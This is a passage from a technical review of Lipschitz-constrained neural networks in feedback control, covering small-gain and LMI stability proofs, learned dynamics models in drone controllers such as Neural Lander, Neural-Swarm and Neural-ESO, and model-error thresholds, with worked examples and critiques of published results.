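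The product of the three layers' spectral norms must stay below 1/30.8 ≈ 0.0325, so a cap shared by all three weight matrices can be as high as 0.319. Takase and colleagues chose 0.31. The controller's Lipschitz constant is then at most 0.31³ ≈ 0.0298 and the loop product is at most about 0.92, so the theorem applies from every starting state. They report that the resulting controller performed inadequately, which they attribute to the strictness of the condition.

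They also trained one controller without caps and another with caps on the hidden layers only. The layer norms are their figures, and the products are calculated by multiplying those norms.

| Aircraft controller | Layer norms | Layer product | Loop product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caps | 9.598, 9.360, 2.411 | 217 | about 6,700 |
| All layers capped | 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.0298 | 0.92 |
| Hidden layers capped | 1, 1, 24 | 24 | about 740 |

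The certified controller is more than 7,000 times less sensitive than the uncapped controller's layer product permits. Part of that factor is slack in the layer product, since the uncapped network may be far less steep than 217. The certified controller is still very weak, because a deviation of one unit in the state can never produce more than 0.03 units of action.

The model aircraft is stable without any controller, as it must be to have a finite gain, so the small-gain proof shows only that the network does not destabilise it. A controller that always outputs zero would also satisfy the small-gain condition, with a loop product of 0.

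A loop product of 0.92 also leaves little room for errors in the norms. If all three true norms were 3 per cent above their caps, the product would exceed 1 and the proof would fail. Takase and colleagues list the final norms as 0.3100, but the margin is so small that the final check on the exported weights is essential.

When a loop has several states, such as a speed in m/s and an angle in radians, the choice of units can also affect whether it passes the condition. Changing the units of one state changes both the plant's gain and the controller's Lipschitz constant, and the two changes need not cancel. If a loop fails in one set of units, it is worth trying several other scalings.

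### Unstable plants need a minimum gain

An unstable plant can turn a small input into an output that grows forever. Its gain is then infinite, and no controller except the zero function could make the product of the plant's and controller's gains less than one. Takase and colleagues encountered this problem with an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright, and did not apply the all-layer method to it.

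As with the plant ẋ = x + u earlier, a low Lipschitz cap can rule out every controller that would work. For an example in discrete time, take x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1u and any controller with zero output at zero and L ≤ 2. Then |u| ≤ 2|x|, so

|x⁺| ≥ 1.2|x| − 0.1 · 2|x| = |x|.

The state never gets closer to zero, whatever the network has learned. In general, stabilising an unstable plant requires a loop gain of at least 1, by the large-gain theorem of Georgiou, Khammash and Megretski (1997). In the example, the energy norm of the state is at most half that of the action on any motion that dies out, so a loop gain of 1 requires a controller gain of at least 2, since 2 × ½ = 1.

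The gain also has an upper limit. With u = −Kx, the loop is x⁺ = (1.2 − 0.1K)x, which converges to zero for K between 2 and 22. A designer who wants a smooth controller for an unstable plant should work out the lower limit first and set the cap well above it.

The pendulum parameters that Takase and colleagues list set a lower limit on the controller's Lipschitz constant. The rod is 0.5 m long with a mass of 0.15 kg, so near the upright position gravity exerts a torque of 0.15 × 9.8 × 0.5 = 0.735 N·m per radian of tilt. A smooth controller has to push back harder than that, so its Lipschitz constant must exceed 0.735. Capping the spectral norm of each of its three matrices at 0.5 would limit the constant to 0.125, which is too small to keep the rod from falling.

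A common way round this is to stabilise the plant with a linear controller and use the network only for a correction. Setting u = −12x + w, where w is the network's output, turns the example plant into x⁺ = 0.1w. This is stable with a gain of 0.1, so the small-gain condition allows any network with L < 10. Near that limit, the combined slope can lie anywhere between −22 and −2, which is the whole range of linear controllers that stabilise the plant. The limit depends on the choice of linear controller. With −7x in place of −12x, the plant's gain is 0.2 and the network's limit falls to 5.

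### Local proofs by linear matrix inequalities

Takase and colleagues also give a method that does not require the plant to have a finite gain. They normalise the hidden layers, leave the output layer unconstrained and, after training, prove stability for a region around the equilibrium. The proof uses a linear matrix inequality test that Yin, Seiler and Arcak proposed in 2020.

A linear matrix inequality requires a symmetric matrix Q, whose entries depend linearly on some unknowns, to be negative definite (or positive definite). Negative definite means vᵀQv < 0 for every vector v ≠ 0. Finding suitable unknowns is a convex problem, so solvers do not get stuck in poor local solutions. In the simplest case, x⁺ = Ax, the unknowns are the entries of a positive definite matrix P. The Lyapunov function V(x) = xᵀPx falls at every step if AᵀPA − P is negative definite.

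Activations are not linear, so the test encloses each one between two straight lines through the equilibrium, a region called a sector. For all inputs, tanh lies between the lines of slope 0 and 1. If its input stays between −1.5 and 1.5, it lies between the lines of slope 0.6 and 1, because tanh(1.5) / 1.5 ≈ 0.60. These narrower limits are called a local sector bound.

The unstable plant x⁺ = 1.2x + 0.1u shows the benefit. Let the controller be a single neuron, u = −4 tanh(x), and write w for tanh(x). With V = x², one step changes V by (1.2x − 0.4w)² − x². For |x| ≤ 1.5 the local sector gives

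(w − 0.6x)(x − w) ≥ 0.

Adding 0.85 times this quantity to the change in V gives

−0.07x² + 0.40xw − 0.69w².

The corresponding matrix has the rows (−0.07, 0.20) and (0.20, −0.69). It is negative definite because its diagonal entries are negative and its determinant is positive. The sum is therefore negative, and since the added part is never negative, the change in V must be negative too. The state therefore converges to zero from every starting point between −1.5 and 1.5. A solver would normally find the multiplier, which is 0.85 here.

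No multiplier works with the global sector, from 0 to 1, because a slope of 0 would mean no control and the plant alone is unstable. A global proof is also impossible for this loop, because the action never exceeds 4 in size and becomes too weak once |x| passes about 1.91.

In the general test, the solver searches for P and one non-negative multiplier per neuron. For each neuron in the first layer, a further inequality ensures that the neuron's input stays in its assumed range for every state in the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. Passing these ranges forward through the network gives the ranges for later layers. Since V falls along every trajectory, no trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid can leave it, and the ellipsoid is a proven part of the region of attraction.

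Spectral normalisation helps this test by keeping the weights small. Small weights in the first layer keep the neuron inputs within a given range for a larger set of states. For instance, a neuron with a weight vector of length 0.5 keeps its input within ±0.5 for all states up to length 1, while one with length 3.4 does so only up to 0.15. Small weights in the later hidden layers keep the inputs to those layers small too, so the sectors stay narrow. Without caps on the weights, the sectors can become so wide that the solver finds no solution.

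For the pendulum, Takase and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with and without caps on the hidden layers:

| Cap on hidden layers | Norm of output layer | Layer product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.171 | 16.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.123 | 2.53 |
| 1.0 | 1.882 | 1.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.836 | 1.71 |

All four products are above the necessary 0.735. With the lowest cap, training made up for the weak hidden layers by increasing the output layer's weights, which a cap on every layer would have prevented. The certified region of attraction was larger with caps than without, and it grew as the cap fell. Learning was slower at the lowest cap, but after 200,000 training steps all the capped controllers moved the pendulum in nearly the same way. On the aircraft, the controller with capped hidden layers also had a larger certified region than the uncapped one and performed about as well,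 although its loop product of 740 is far too large to pass the small-gain test.

These results support the method only loosely. Takase and colleagues plot the regions without giving their sizes, and the pendulum plots come from one of three training runs. The proofs also concern linear models. Some of the pendulum runs start at a tilt of π radians, where a real rod hangs straight down and gravity exerts no torque on it, but the linear model has a torque of 0.735π ≈ 2.3 N·m. A certified region that extends to such angles therefore describes only the linear model.

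Capping the hidden layers gives no useful limit on the response to sensor errors either. The aircraft controller has a layer product of 24, about 800 times that of the fully capped controller. Anyone who needs both guarantees has to state both and include the output layer's final norm in the action bound.

Jin and Lavaei took a related approach in 2018, bounding the controller's gradients and checking stability by solving a semidefinite program, the type of optimisation problem that includes linear matrix inequalities. Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural-Network Controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, compute the cap itself from a Lyapunov condition. Their plants are nonlinear, and the parameters lie in a known range and change only occasionally, such as a quadcopter's payload or the layout of a power grid after a fault. The equilibrium may shift when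 a parameter changes.

Talukder and Kumar split the plant into a linear part and a nonlinear remainder, bound the slopes of the remainder, and search for a large Lipschitz constant for the network at which the stability condition still holds for every parameter value. The search also yields an operating region and a smaller set of starting states from which the system stays in that region and converges to the equilibrium for the current parameters. They then train the network with its Lipschitz constant capped at the value found.

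This order of work suits spectral normalisation, which needs a target value. However, spectral normalisation bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant, while Talukder and Kumar measure a vector's length by its largest component. A network with p measurements as input and a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of L has a constant of at most √p · L in their norm. With four measurements, the layer product must therefore stay below half of their cap.

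### Comparing pairs of trajectories

The proofs so far assume a known equilibrium, and usually that the network outputs zero when its input is zero. A trained network has biases, which can move the equilibrium or remove it. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse the difference between two trajectories of the same loop, in which the biases cancel. Their incremental gain compares the distance between two outputs with the distance between the disturbances that caused them.

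The incremental small-gain condition, which they use as a baseline, is a linear matrix inequality too. Let x⁺ = Ax + Bw, where w is the network's output, and write Δ for the difference between two trajectories. The condition asks for a positive definite P such that V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx satisfies

V(AΔx + BΔw) − V(Δx) + ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δw‖² / L² < 0

for all Δx and Δw that are not both zero. The Lipschitz bound gives ‖Δw‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖, so the last two terms on the left add up to zero or more. V must then fall, and the two trajectories converge. The network enters only through L. The size of the matrix therefore depends on the number of states and network outputs, and a network with 5,000 layers needs no larger a matrix than one with two.

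A test that includes every neuron, like that of Yin, Seiler and Arcak, gives tighter results, but its size grows with the network. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues use a fast Lipschitz estimation algorithm to summarise all layers except the last, and replace the single number L with matrices that record which directions in the state affect which outputs. Their matrices grow with the widths of the last two layers but not with depth.

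They compared the three approaches on two artificial plants, with 50 neurons per layer, and on a spacecraft docking with another. Each number is a proven upper bound on the incremental gain from disturbance to output, so lower is better. For the two scalable methods, the table gives the best result among several Lipschitz estimators.

| System | All neurons | New condition | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
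| One state, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The docking example is the closest to a real design. A linear controller stabilises the 12 kg spacecraft, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction, and the thrusters may be up to 5 per cent stronger or weaker than modelled. Compared with the full test, which keeps every neuron, small gain overstates the effect of a thrust disturbance by at least 56 per cent and the new condition overstates it by 7 per cent. The full test ran out of memory at 80 layers on a laptop with 16 GB, but most controllers have only a few layers. For those, the full test is practical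 and there is little reason to use small gain instead.

Convergence between trajectories is weaker than convergence to a point. Wang and colleagues show this with the system x⁺ = (0.5 + β)x + b, where β alternates between 0.1 and 0.2 and the constant b represents the network's bias. Any two trajectories approach each other, but with b = 1 they all end up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. If one trajectory converges to a point, all the others converge to the same point, so a complete proof of stability must also show that such a trajectory exists.

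### Staying close to a trusted controller

An engineer may already have a working controller and want to know how far a neural replacement can depart from it. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) compare the real plant under the network π with a linear reference model under a trusted controller π*, starting both from the same state, and bound the distance between their outputs.

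If x is the state of the real plant and x̂ that of the reference, the two actions differ by

π(x) − π*(x̂) = [π(x) − π(x̂)] + [π(x̂) − π*(x̂)].

The first bracket is the network's reaction to the difference between the two states. By the mean value theorem it equals the network's Jacobian, at some point between x and x̂, times x − x̂. (A network with several outputs needs a separate point for each.) A Lipschitz cap would limit the size of this Jacobian, but Zenati and Aouf use the trained network's actual Jacobian, sign included. The second bracket is the training error along the reference trajectory. They split it into a linear part and a remainder, and they enclose the remainder and the plant's own nonlinearity in sectors. A matrix inequality then yields a number γ with

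‖y − ŷ‖ < γ · √(‖d‖² + ‖x̂‖²),

where y and ŷ are the two outputs and d is the reference command. A related inequality limits the largest deviation at any moment instead of its energy.

The first example is a robot arm with one joint and a controller with 13 hidden neurons, for which the article reports γ = 0.04009. This figure conflicts with the article's printed derivatives. According to those derivatives, the network's torque rises by 11.21 per radian when the arm is at rest, while gravity pulls the arm back with a coefficient of only 10. The arm would then move away from rest by itself, and no finite γ could hold. The simulated arm follows the reference closely, which suggests that the printed derivatives are wrong, but a reader cannot confirm the certificate from the published numbers.

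The article also uses γ to draw a band around the reference trajectory and treats the arm as certain to stay inside it always. An energy bound does not justify such a band, because a deviation of 1 radian that lasts a thousandth of a second has an energy norm of only 0.03. The inequality for the largest deviation would justify it, but Zenati and Aouf give no values from that inequality for either of their examples.

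Their second example is a simulated Mars landing, in which a network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons replaces a guidance method from the Apollo programme. The values of γ are 0.0988, 0.1992 and 0.1581 for the three position coordinates, and 0.0119, 0.0244 and 0.0158 for the velocities. Zenati and Aouf interpret these as worst-case errors between 1.19 and 19.92 per cent of the reference outputs. However, their definition puts the whole reference state in the denominator, combining positions in metres with velocities in metres per second. The listed starting point is about 8,400 m from the landing site, and the starting speed is about 232 m/s. If the energies were in proportion to these values, 1.19 per cent would be a velocity error of about 100 m/s.

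In 100 simulated landings, the lander touched down between 170 m short of the target and 70 m beyond it along one horizontal axis, after starting more than 8 km away. Along the other axis, where it started about 4 km away, the errors ranged from −460 to 90 m. The errors were larger on the axis with the larger γ, as Zenati and Aouf had expected. The proof applies to continuous time, so it doesn't account for the delay and rounding of a digital controller. It also requires a differentiable network, which excludes ReLU.

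Of the two landings plotted in detail, one fails even though its trajectory stays within the predicted region. A proven bound on the distance from the reference guarantees a safe landing only if every trajectory within that bound lands safely, which must be checked separately against the mission's requirements.

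## Bounding a learned dynamics model used inside the controller

In the proofs so far, the normalised network was the controller. Spectral normalisation can also be applied to a network that predicts an unknown force, which a conventional control law then cancels. For example, if a cruise controller predicts that a hill will slow the car by 0.3 m/s², it can add 0.15 to the throttle before the speed drops. Here the Lipschitz bound applies to the learned dynamics model, and stability comes from the feedback in the conventional law.

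Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, did this for a four-rotor drone. Close to the ground, the air that the rotors push down increases the drone's lift, which can keep it from touching down. The drone's motion obeys

m v̇ = m g + R f_u + f_a,

where m is the mass, v the velocity, g the gravity vector, f_u the rotor thrust, R the drone's orientation and f_a the unknown aerodynamic force. A pilot flew the drone by hand for 350 seconds, mostly at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m. Motion-capture cameras recorded the flight, and Shi and colleagues calculated f_a as the part of the acceleration that gravity and thrust did not explain. They then trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to predict f_a from the height, velocity, orientation and motor command.

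### A command that depends on itself

The control law works out the rotor force f̄ that it would need if there were no aerodynamic force, then subtracts the network's prediction f̂. But the prediction depends on the motor command u, because faster rotors move more air. The command therefore has to satisfy an equation with u on both sides:

u = B₀⁻¹ η(u).

Here u is the vector of the four squared motor speeds, and the matrix B₀ converts them into one thrust and three torques. The vector η(u) contains the desired thrust and torques, where the desired thrust is the component of f̄ − f̂(u) along the rotor axis.

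Shi and colleagues solve the equation by substitution, inserting the previous command on the right to get the next one. Let L_a be the network's Lipschitz constant. With the drone's state held fixed, two commands u₁ and u₂ lead to new commands that are at most

σ(B₀⁻¹) · L_a · ‖u₁ − u₂‖

apart. If σ(B₀⁻¹) · L_a < 1, every substitution brings any two commands closer together by at least that factor. The equation then has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting command.

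A one-dimensional example shows why the condition matters. Suppose the drone needs 14 N of upward force, and the network predicts a lift of 0.5 + 0.1T newtons at thrust T. The thrust must then satisfy T = 14 − (0.5 + 0.1T) = 13.5 − 0.1T. Starting from 14, repeatedly substituting T into the right-hand side gives 12.1, 12.29 and 12.271, which approach the solution, 12.273. With a slope of 1.5, the equation T = 13.5 − 1.5T still has a solution, 5.4, but repeated substitution moves away from it. Starting from 6, it gives 4.5, 6.75 and 3.375.

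The published condition is stricter than necessary. The network affects only the thrust, so the torque columns of B₀⁻¹ do not matter. If each rotor's thrust is c_T times its squared speed, the thrust column has length 1/(2c_T), and L_a < 2c_T is enough. This bound means that the predicted force must respond less to the motor command than the thrust does.

Whether a network meets this condition depends on the units of u. The drone weighs 14.4 N. Suppose it hovers at about 6,400 rpm, the speed used in the paper's plots. If u is in squared rpm, c_T is roughly 9 × 10⁻⁸ N per squared rpm, and a network with L_a = 1 in those units exceeds the limit by a factor of more than five million. If u is squared speed divided by its value at hover, c_T is 3.6 N, and a network with L_a = 1 is at 0.14 times the limit. Shi and colleagues report neither c_T nor how they scaled the network's inputs, so a reader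 cannot check the condition from the paper.

### The tracking-error ball

Let the position error p̃ be the vector from the drone's desired position to its actual position, and let s = dp̃/dt + Λp̃, where Λ is a positive definite matrix chosen by the designer. If s stays at zero, p̃ decays exponentially. The control law includes a feedback force −Ks that drives s towards zero.

The drone makes only one substitution per time step, so it cancels the force predicted for the previous command. The closed loop is

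m ṡ = −K s + [f̂(uₖ) − f̂(uₖ₋₁)] + ε,

where ε = f_a − f̂ is the residual model error. The proof rests on these assumptions:

1. The desired position, velocity and acceleration are bounded.
2. From one step to the next, the command changes by at most ρ‖s‖, for a small number ρ.
3. The residual error never exceeds ε_m for any state and command in a fixed bounded set, and the flight stays in that set.
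4. A separate attitude controller turns the drone so that the rotors deliver the desired force.

Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of K, and use the Lyapunov function V = ½m‖s‖². The bracketed term is at most L_aρ‖s‖, so

V̇ ≤ −(λ − L_aρ)‖s‖² + ε_m‖s‖.

If λ > L_aρ, V falls whenever ‖s‖ is larger than ε_m / (λ − L_aρ). Solving the inequality gives

‖s(t)‖ ≤ ‖s(0)‖ · exp(−(λ − L_aρ)t/m) + ε_m / (λ − L_aρ).

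The first term decays exponentially, so the position error converges to the tracking-error ball, whose radius is ε_m / (λ_Λ(λ − L_aρ)), where λ_Λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Λ.

For example, with a residual error ε_m of up to 0.5 N, a feedback gain λ of 5 N per m/s, L_aρ = 0.5 and λ_Λ = 2 per second, the drone ends up within 0.5 / (2 × 4.5) ≈ 0.056 m of its target. The theorem also covers the same control law without a network, where L_a is 0 and ε_m is the size of the whole unknown force. If that force can reach 2 N, the radius is 2 / (2 × 5) = 0.2 m, and a constant lift of 2 N would hold the drone exactly 20 cm too high. A network therefore improves the guarantee only if it reduces ε_m enough to outweigh the L_aρ term.

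The second assumption is hard to accept as written, because it does not allow the command to change when s = 0, and a drone that follows an accelerating path perfectly often has to change its command. Shi and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the position loop runs at about 10 Hz, the attitude loop above 100 Hz and the motor loop above 5 kHz. That argument supports bounding the change in the command by a small constant Δ, but not by a multiple of ‖s‖. Using Δ directly repairs the proof and gives a radius of (ε_m + L_aΔ)/λ for s. A steeper network then increases this radius, but it does not threaten stability as long as the substitution still converges.

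### Support for the assumed error bound

The theorem bounds the tracking error if the model error is bounded. Shi and colleagues describe the controller as globally exponentially stable under bounded learning errors, but they assume this bound only for a limited set of states and commands and do not prove that the drone stays within that set.

Normalisation helps to justify a value for ε_m. If the true force has Lipschitz constant L_f and the network has L_a, the Lipschitz constant of the residual error is at most L_f + L_a, so an error measured at one state bounds the error at nearby states. Suppose the measured error is 0.2 N and L_f is 4 N per unit of scaled input. At a distance of 0.1, a network with L_a = 1 can be wrong by at most 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7 N. With L_a = 247, the bound is 25.3 N, which is more than the drone's weight.

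Normalisation cannot fix two problems with this argument. First, nobody knows L_f for the real air flow, which may change sharply at places such as the edge of a table. Second, the measurements would have to cover the whole set densely, and with 12 inputs, even ten values per input would require 10¹² measurements. A very low cap can also increase the model's error, because a network that is flatter than the true force cannot fit it.

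Shi and colleagues instead cite findings that networks predict well on new data from almost the same distribution as the training data. Such findings usually concern average error, while ε_m is a worst-case error. The distribution also changes when the controller takes over from the pilot. The paper gives no values for ε_m, ρ or the gains, so readers can't calculate the guaranteed radius and compare it with the flight results.

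### Flight tests

In the first version of the paper, Shi and colleagues compared their method with a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which corrects in proportion to the position and velocity errors. The drone flew up to 1 m and back down ten times with each controller. It ended 13 cm above the ground with the PD controller but landed with the network. The network also reduced the mean sideways error from 7.2 to 0.7 cm in one direction and from 3.2 to 2.1 cm in the other. In a second task, the drone also moved half a metre along both horizontal axes, and the network reduced the final height error from 11.9 cm to zero.

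The PD controller is a weak baseline for landing, because a constant extra lift leaves it with a constant error. Control engineers usually remove such an error with an integral term, which adds up past errors, but neither controller in this comparison had one. In the later version, Shi and colleagues tried a baseline with an integral term and found that its performance was sensitive to the gain, especially on moving trajectories.

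In a harder test, also in the later version, the drone flew an ellipse every ten seconds, passing just above a table and then beyond its edge. The researchers collected new data near the table and added the horizontal position to the network's inputs. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. In the landing task, replacing the network with a linear model reduced the height error, but the drone still did not reach the ground, and a constant correction caused a large error during take-off.

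There is less evidence on normalisation itself. Shi and colleagues report that a network trained without it, with a Lipschitz constant of 247, could crash the drone. They do not say how many flights they tried or what caused the crash. The repeated substitution could have diverged, or the network could have made a bad prediction in an unfamiliar state.

Shi and colleagues also plotted the predictions of a normalised network (Lipschitz constant 1) and an unnormalised one (4.97). The training data covered vertical speeds of up to 1 m/s, and the plots extend to descents at 2 m/s. Beyond the training range, the normalised network's predictions are much smoother, which they interpret as generalisation. However, the plots include no measured forces for these faster descents, so they do not show that the smoother predictions are more accurate.

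### Forces between drones

*Neural-Swarm* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the air that drones push onto one another. Its drones weigh 34 g each, and one hovering 30 cm above another pushes it down with a force equal to the weight of 9 g. One network processes the relative position and velocity of each neighbour, and a second network predicts the force from the sum of the outputs. Because the outputs are summed, the order of the neighbours makes no difference, and the same networks work for any number of drones.

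Shi and colleagues normalised both networks, but the sum over neighbours also affects the bound. With n neighbours, the Lipschitz constant of the whole model can reach √n times the product of the two networks' constants, so a certificate has to include the largest number of neighbours it covers.

The predicted force no longer depends on the drone's own motor command, so there is no equation to solve by substitution and L_a disappears from the tracking result. The control law has an integral term, which cancels any constant error in the prediction. The radius of the ball is d_m / (λ_Λ²λ), where d_m is an assumed limit on how fast the residual error changes. If the neighbours' relative motion is limited, normalisation limits how fast the prediction changes, but a separate limit is needed on how fast the true force changes.

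In the tests, drones at different heights swapped sides, so they were all briefly stacked above one another. The table gives the largest height error, in centimetres, of any drone over six swaps.

| Controller | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 9.4 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Network trained on 2 drones | 2.7 | 15.0 | 29.4 | n/a |
| Network trained on 3 drones | 2.6 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
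| Network trained on 4 drones | 2.4 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

The networks trained on three or four drones also worked with five. But the network trained on two drones, which was also normalised, did worse than no network when three or four drones flew. Its training data contained no case of several drones acting on one at the same time. A smooth network can still predict the wrong force, and when the controller cancels that prediction, it adds a force that the feedback has to overcome.

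A follow-up, *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020), mixes drones of two sizes and treats the ground as another kind of neighbour. It also corrects for motor delay and adds a motion planner that keeps the predicted forces within limits. Sixteen drones flew with vertical gaps as small as 24 cm, where earlier work had required 60 cm, and the worst tracking errors were up to three times smaller than without the network.

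The proof in *Neural-Swarm2* again assumes limits on the residual error and its rate of change. Shi and colleagues state that these limits follow from the network's Lipschitz constant, given a fixed number of drones and standard assumptions about the training data. The limits depend mainly on the assumptions about the data, since the Lipschitz constant contains no information about the true force.

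### Lipschitz-constrained models in predictive control

Model predictive control uses a dynamics model differently. At every step, an optimiser searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, applies the first action and starts again. Nothing is cancelled, but errors can build up over the predicted steps. If the model has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state and is wrong by at most ε at each step, the prediction after k steps is off by at most

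ε(1 + L + L² + ⋯ + Lᵏ⁻¹).

If a learned dynamics model has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state and a one-step error of at most ε, its prediction error after ten steps is at most 10ε for L = 1 and about 113ε for L = 1.5. A low constant limits how errors accumulate, but a model of an unstable plant needs L > 1 to be accurate.

In *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, Tan and Wu (2023) built Lipschitz-bounded dynamics models for chemical processes. Every weight matrix except the last has a spectral norm of 1, so the norm of the last matrix bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. Instead of ReLU, the networks use GroupSort, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. Sorting preserves a vector's length, whereas ReLU discards negative values. Earlier work had found that combining norm limits with activations like ReLU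 greatly restricts what a network can represent. Tan and Wu prove that their networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

Predictive control of a simulated chemical process worked better with these models than with ordinary networks when the training data were noisy. Tan and Wu also report that noisy data can give ordinary networks Lipschitz constants several orders of magnitude higher. They prove a bound on the expected prediction error, but it holds only with a certain probability and for data from the same distribution. Like the findings cited for Neural Lander, it does not provide the worst-case ε that a stability proof requires.

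### Correcting the prediction in flight

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model error during flight instead of assuming a limit on its size. An extended state observer (ESO) runs a simple model of the drone alongside the real drone. If the real drone rises faster than the model predicts, the observer increases its estimate of the upward force. In Neural-ESO, a normalised network predicts most of the unknown force, the observer estimates the remainder, and a PD control law cancels the sum. The network takes the previous command as input, so there is again no equation to solve by substitution.

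The proof assumes limits on how fast the true force and the motor command change. If the network has a Lipschitz constant L_N, its prediction changes at most L_N times as fast as its inputs. The inputs depend on how well the drone tracks its path, so the tracking error and the observer's error affect each other. Both errors stay bounded if

λ_e > δ₁ + (b κ L_N)² / δ₂ and

λ_o > δ₂ + δ₃ + 2b L_N + a² / δ₁.

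Here λ_e and λ_o measure how strongly the controller and the observer reduce their own errors. The number a measures the observer's effect on the tracking error, b measures how strongly changes in the force disturb the observer, and κ grows with the controller's gains. The designer can choose any positive values for δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. As in the small-gain theorem, the controller and the observer must each damp their own errors faster than the other increases them.

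A smaller L_N makes both inequalities easier to satisfy, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a parameter that can be tuned to balance accuracy and robustness. But they never substitute numbers into the inequalities, so the paper does not establish that the drone in their experiments satisfies them. Checking this would also require converting L_N to physical units, because the network's inputs and outputs are scaled.

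The guaranteed error bound is also smallest when L_N = 0, which would make the network useless, because the proof adds the maximum rates of change of the prediction and the true force without accounting for any cancellation between them. The proof can show that a sufficiently smooth network does no serious harm, but the evidence that using one helps comes from the experiments.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a drone, using a network trained on landings on flat ground. The drone landed on flat ground, landed next to a slope, and flew a fast figure-eight near the ground. The table gives the mean height error in centimetres over five runs, using the error after the drone has settled for landings and the root-mean-square error for the figure-eight.

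| Controller | Flat landing | Landing near slope | Fast figure-eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 10.95 | n/a | 4.08 |
| PD with network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| PD with observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Neural-ESO | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

Neural-ESO was the most accurate under its training conditions, but the observer without a network did better in both unfamiliar settings. On the figure-eight, adding the network without the observer gave worse results than the PD controller alone, much as with the swarm network trained on two drones.

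The researchers also varied the cap on the network's Lipschitz constant:

| Cap L_N | Flat landing | Landing near slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

The best cap was 1.0 on flat ground and 0.5 near the slope. With a cap of 0.2, the network was too smooth to fit the force, and the landing on flat ground was slightly worse than with the PD controller with a network (2.49 cm). Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that their method was better at every cap below 2. Small differences mean little here, because each setting had five runs and several of the standard deviations are about 2 cm, as large as the means.

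For the figure-eight, Zhang and colleagues then retrained the network on 30 seconds of flight in the new conditions, using the combined estimate from the network and observer as the training target. The error fell from 4.09 to 0.89 cm, less than half the error with the observer alone.

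## Deriving how much model error the certificate tolerates

The drone proofs derive a tracking error from an assumed limit on the model error. Conversely, given a proof that the controller stabilises the dynamics model, one can calculate how large the model error can get before the proof fails for the plant. This limit is the model-error threshold.

### The threshold for a single step

Let F̂(x) = f̂(x, π(x)) be the next state that the model predicts under the controller π, and let F(x) be the plant's actual next state. Suppose a designer has found a Lyapunov function V with Lipschitz constant L that falls by at least m at every state of some region:

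V(x) − V(F̂(x)) ≥ m.

Let e be the largest distance between F(x) and F̂(x) in that region. V differs by at most Le between these two points, so

V(F(x)) ≤ V(F̂(x)) + Le ≤ V(x) − m + Le.

If e < m/L, V therefore also decreases on the plant, by at least m − Le per step. Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function V, not of the controller.

Multiplying V by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves the threshold unchanged, so neither m nor L means much alone. Any positive multiple of a valid Lyapunov function is also valid, so on a bounded set a designer can scale V down until its Lipschitz constant meets a given cap. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses this argument to justify capping the Lipschitz constant of the network for V, with spectral normalisation as one way to enforce the cap. A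 controller can't be rescaled in the same way, because scaling its output changes the actions.

For any choice of V, the threshold m/L is at most the length of the shortest step the model takes in the region, because V cannot fall by more than L times the distance the state moves. This gives a quick check on someone else's certificate. If the model moves the state by only 0.02 somewhere in the region, a claimed threshold of 0.05 must be wrong.

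The argument works best on a level set, the set of all states where V is at most some value c. As long as V keeps falling, the plant cannot leave this set, so the error limit only has to hold inside it. The Neural Lander proof needs a separate assumption that the drone stays where its error limit applies.

### Convergence to a ball around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium the model does not move the state, so V cannot fall there. Because V and the model are continuous, V falls very little at nearby states. Close enough to the equilibrium, a fixed model error outweighs this decrease and the proof fails.

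The cruise controller illustrates this. Let x be the deviation from the set speed, and suppose the controller updates the throttle every 0.4 s and holds it in between. One step then gives

x⁺ = 0.96x + 0.78u, with u = −0.2x,

which is about 0.8x. Take V = |x|, so L = 1 and V falls by 0.2|x| per step. If the model can be wrong by 0.05 m/s per step, which corresponds to a slope of a little over 1 per cent, V still falls on the plant whenever 0.2|x| > 0.05, or |x| > 0.25. More precisely,

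|xₖ| ≤ 0.8ᵏ|x₀| + 0.25,

so the deviation converges to a ball of radius 0.25 m/s. The result cannot be improved, because a constant error of 0.05 in one direction holds the car exactly 0.25 m/s away from the set speed.

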